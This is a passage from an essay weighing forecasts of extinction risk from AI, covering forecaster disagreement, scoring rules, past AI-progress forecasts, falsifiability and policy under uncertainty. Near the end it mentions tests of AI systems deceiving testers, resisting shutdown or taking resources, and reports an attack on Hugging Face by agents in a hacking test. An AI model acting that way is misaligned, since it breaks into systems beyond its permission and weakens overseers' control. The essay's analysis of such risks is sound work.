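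Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that car insurers, who have past cases to draw on, might change their estimate of a driver's risk by 20% if they chose a different comparison group. Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, thinks that even events that look unique belong to some comparison group. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from a treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such comparisons can work in politics, but they say the groups people have tried for AI, such as extinct animals or the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

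A good theory can make up for missing cases. No one has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a very large one will strike. In 1942, physicists feared that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it. They could test the fear on paper because they understood the physics. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave or how governments would respond.

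Narayanan and Kapoor say that without past cases or a theory to work from, forecasters are guessing, and the guesses differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates above 1%, and a quarter gave estimates close to zero.

A track record might still show whose forecasts to trust, but ordinary scoring barely detects people who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

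That number applies only if the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck affects their scores in much the same way, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Only 1,000 or so of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. A large forecasting website could collect that many in time, so the general problem of scoring rare events looks manageable. But extinction is still hard to compare with anything else, so a person who is good at forecasting rare floods and coups may have no special skill at forecasting the end of humanity.

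They also think the scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high. This can't have had much effect on the superforecasters of 2022, whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They set those reasons aside because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. A reader who thinks the burden falls on people building a possibly dangerous machine could accept nearly everything else they say and still draw the opposite conclusion about policy.

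### The record on AI progress

Past forecasts about AI include mistakes in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their most common forecast was 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to interest an audience but leaves so long a wait that few people will remember to check.

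Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which LEAP's panel predicted how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute had already found that specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

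The programming result is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader of the institute's account pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but between them they had solved three different problems. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still badly wrong about the score, and the pattern across four tests is harder to explain by luck.

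Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of forecasting milestones like these is evidence of skill at forecasting more of them, provided the milestones are meaningful. When they wrote, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but only because the question defined parity by scores in graduate-level exams, which they consider a poor guide even to whether AI will replace workers.

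Someone who predicts progress correctly can still be wrong about the danger. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected the world's population to keep growing rapidly, and it did. He also expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s, but farmers adopted better crops and most of those deaths never happened. A researcher could likewise predict correctly how soon AI will surpass people but misjudge what people will do to protect themselves.

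The record still has some bearing on danger, because many people's estimates of the risk depend on how fast they expect AI to improve. The superforecasters of 2022 raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, but only to 1%. If they underestimated how fast AI would improve, they probably underestimated the danger too. But correcting that mistake would not bring their estimate near the 20% given by the most worried experts.

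### Could anything refute the claim?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, replied in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*: "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." That is, scientists should be able to say what observation would prove them wrong.

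A probability is hard to refute by waiting. Suppose someone starts with even odds between two views, one that gives extinction a 10% chance over the next decade and one that gives it 0.1%. If everyone survives the decade, the probability of the more worried view falls only from 50% to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.999) ≈ 47%.

If the worried view had instead given extinction a 90% chance, survival would reduce that view's probability to about 9%. Survival would therefore be strong evidence against confident pessimists but very weak evidence against Hubinger, while extinction would leave nobody to record that the pessimists were right.

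Khlaaf's objection applies more strongly to how some people defend the claim. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, says that making and spreading a deadly virus involves many delicate steps, and that laws and controlled supply chains already block people from making chemical weapons whose blueprints are public. Khlaaf adds that nuclear weapons systems have no connection to the public internet. Nate Soares considers such details beside the point, because a superintelligence would find methods that people can't imagine. That may be true, but it means that no list of obstacles could count against his view. Xing calls this argument "handwaving" and wants measurable evidence before anyone makes laws.

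Researchers can still test parts of the claim. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, sees no basis for announcing extinction by a particular year, but argues that researchers can study the mechanisms, test the components and say which observations would change their forecasts. They can check whether AI systems deceive the people testing them, resist being switched off or take resources they weren't given. Each experiment could come out either way. If increasingly capable systems kept passing such tests, and researchers had good reason to think the systems were not faking, the case for danger would weaken.

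A prediction can also come true for reasons other than the theory behind it. Oreskes gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who concluded in 1847 that doctors were killing new mothers with matter from the corpses they had dissected. Fewer women died after he had the doctors wash their hands, as he predicted, but the cause was germs, which he knew nothing about. The attack on Hugging Face similarly fitted Stephen Omohundro's theory of machine goals, but it may have happened only because the agents were in a hacking test. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving similar agents goals unrelated to hacking and seeing whether they still break in.

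Climate models have a milder form of the same weakness. Oreskes notes that when a model fails to reproduce the past, scientists often adjust it instead of rejecting it, and that long-range predictions can't be tested until it is too late for the results to be useful. She thinks some scepticism would be justified if the models were the only evidence. The last step in the case about AI, from misbehaving systems to the end of human control, still has little support besides argument.

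### Acting without a reliable number

A government that refuses to use any estimate still has to decide what to do. If it carries on as before, it is acting as though the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a judgment about probabilities. Commenting on the essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. He liked their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

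Véliz instead takes the spread of estimates as a sign that they reveal little about the world. She says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so she evidently doesn't regard all the estimates as equally worthless.

Disagreement can even support the priority claim. In the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried experts, the sceptics ended with a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the others with 20%. An official who thinks the sceptics are 90% likely to be right, and who has no other view to consider, should put the risk at

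0.90 × 0.12% + 0.10 × 20% ≈ 2.1%.

Almost all of that comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong. In Charles Jones's main model, spending on safety becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about a third of 1%. She would be above that level if she gave the worried experts slightly more than a 1% chance of being right, although his model covers a shorter period. She could ignore the problem only if she were about 99% sure that they were mistaken, and a dispute among informed people rarely justifies that much confidence.

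Bates, whose own best estimate of the risk is 1.6%, warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by factors of ten or a hundred. The official's average of 2.1% means that the danger is probably tiny but might be enormous, not that anyone thinks it is about 2%. Finding out which is true would be very valuable, so her uncertainty supports research more clearly than it supports an expensive prohibition.

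This reasoning fails if anyone can earn a 1% weight just by making a frightening claim. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what readers would do if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would give that forecast a 1% weight and start preparing. The worried experts deserve more weight because their arguments have survived years of criticism and some of their predictions about AI behaviour have come true in weaker systems. But no calculation shows that the weight should be 10% rather than 0.1%, and at 0.1% the official's estimate would be 0.14%, well below Jones's threshold.

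Disagreement does not favour one policy either. Some people think that slowing AI would be dangerous, and the official has to give their view some weight as well. She would also have to treat other disputed dangers in the same way, so it is hard to rank superintelligence first on the basis of disagreement alone.

The argument for priority also looks suspicious because it seems to succeed whether experts agree that the danger is large or disagree about it. Agreement that the danger is tiny would count against it, if it came from people with different training and interests who had reached that view from different kinds of evidence. The superforecasters of 2022 came closest to this, since three-quarters of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% or less. But they share a method that starts from how slowly the world usually changes, so if that method fails for AI, most of them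 will be wrong together.
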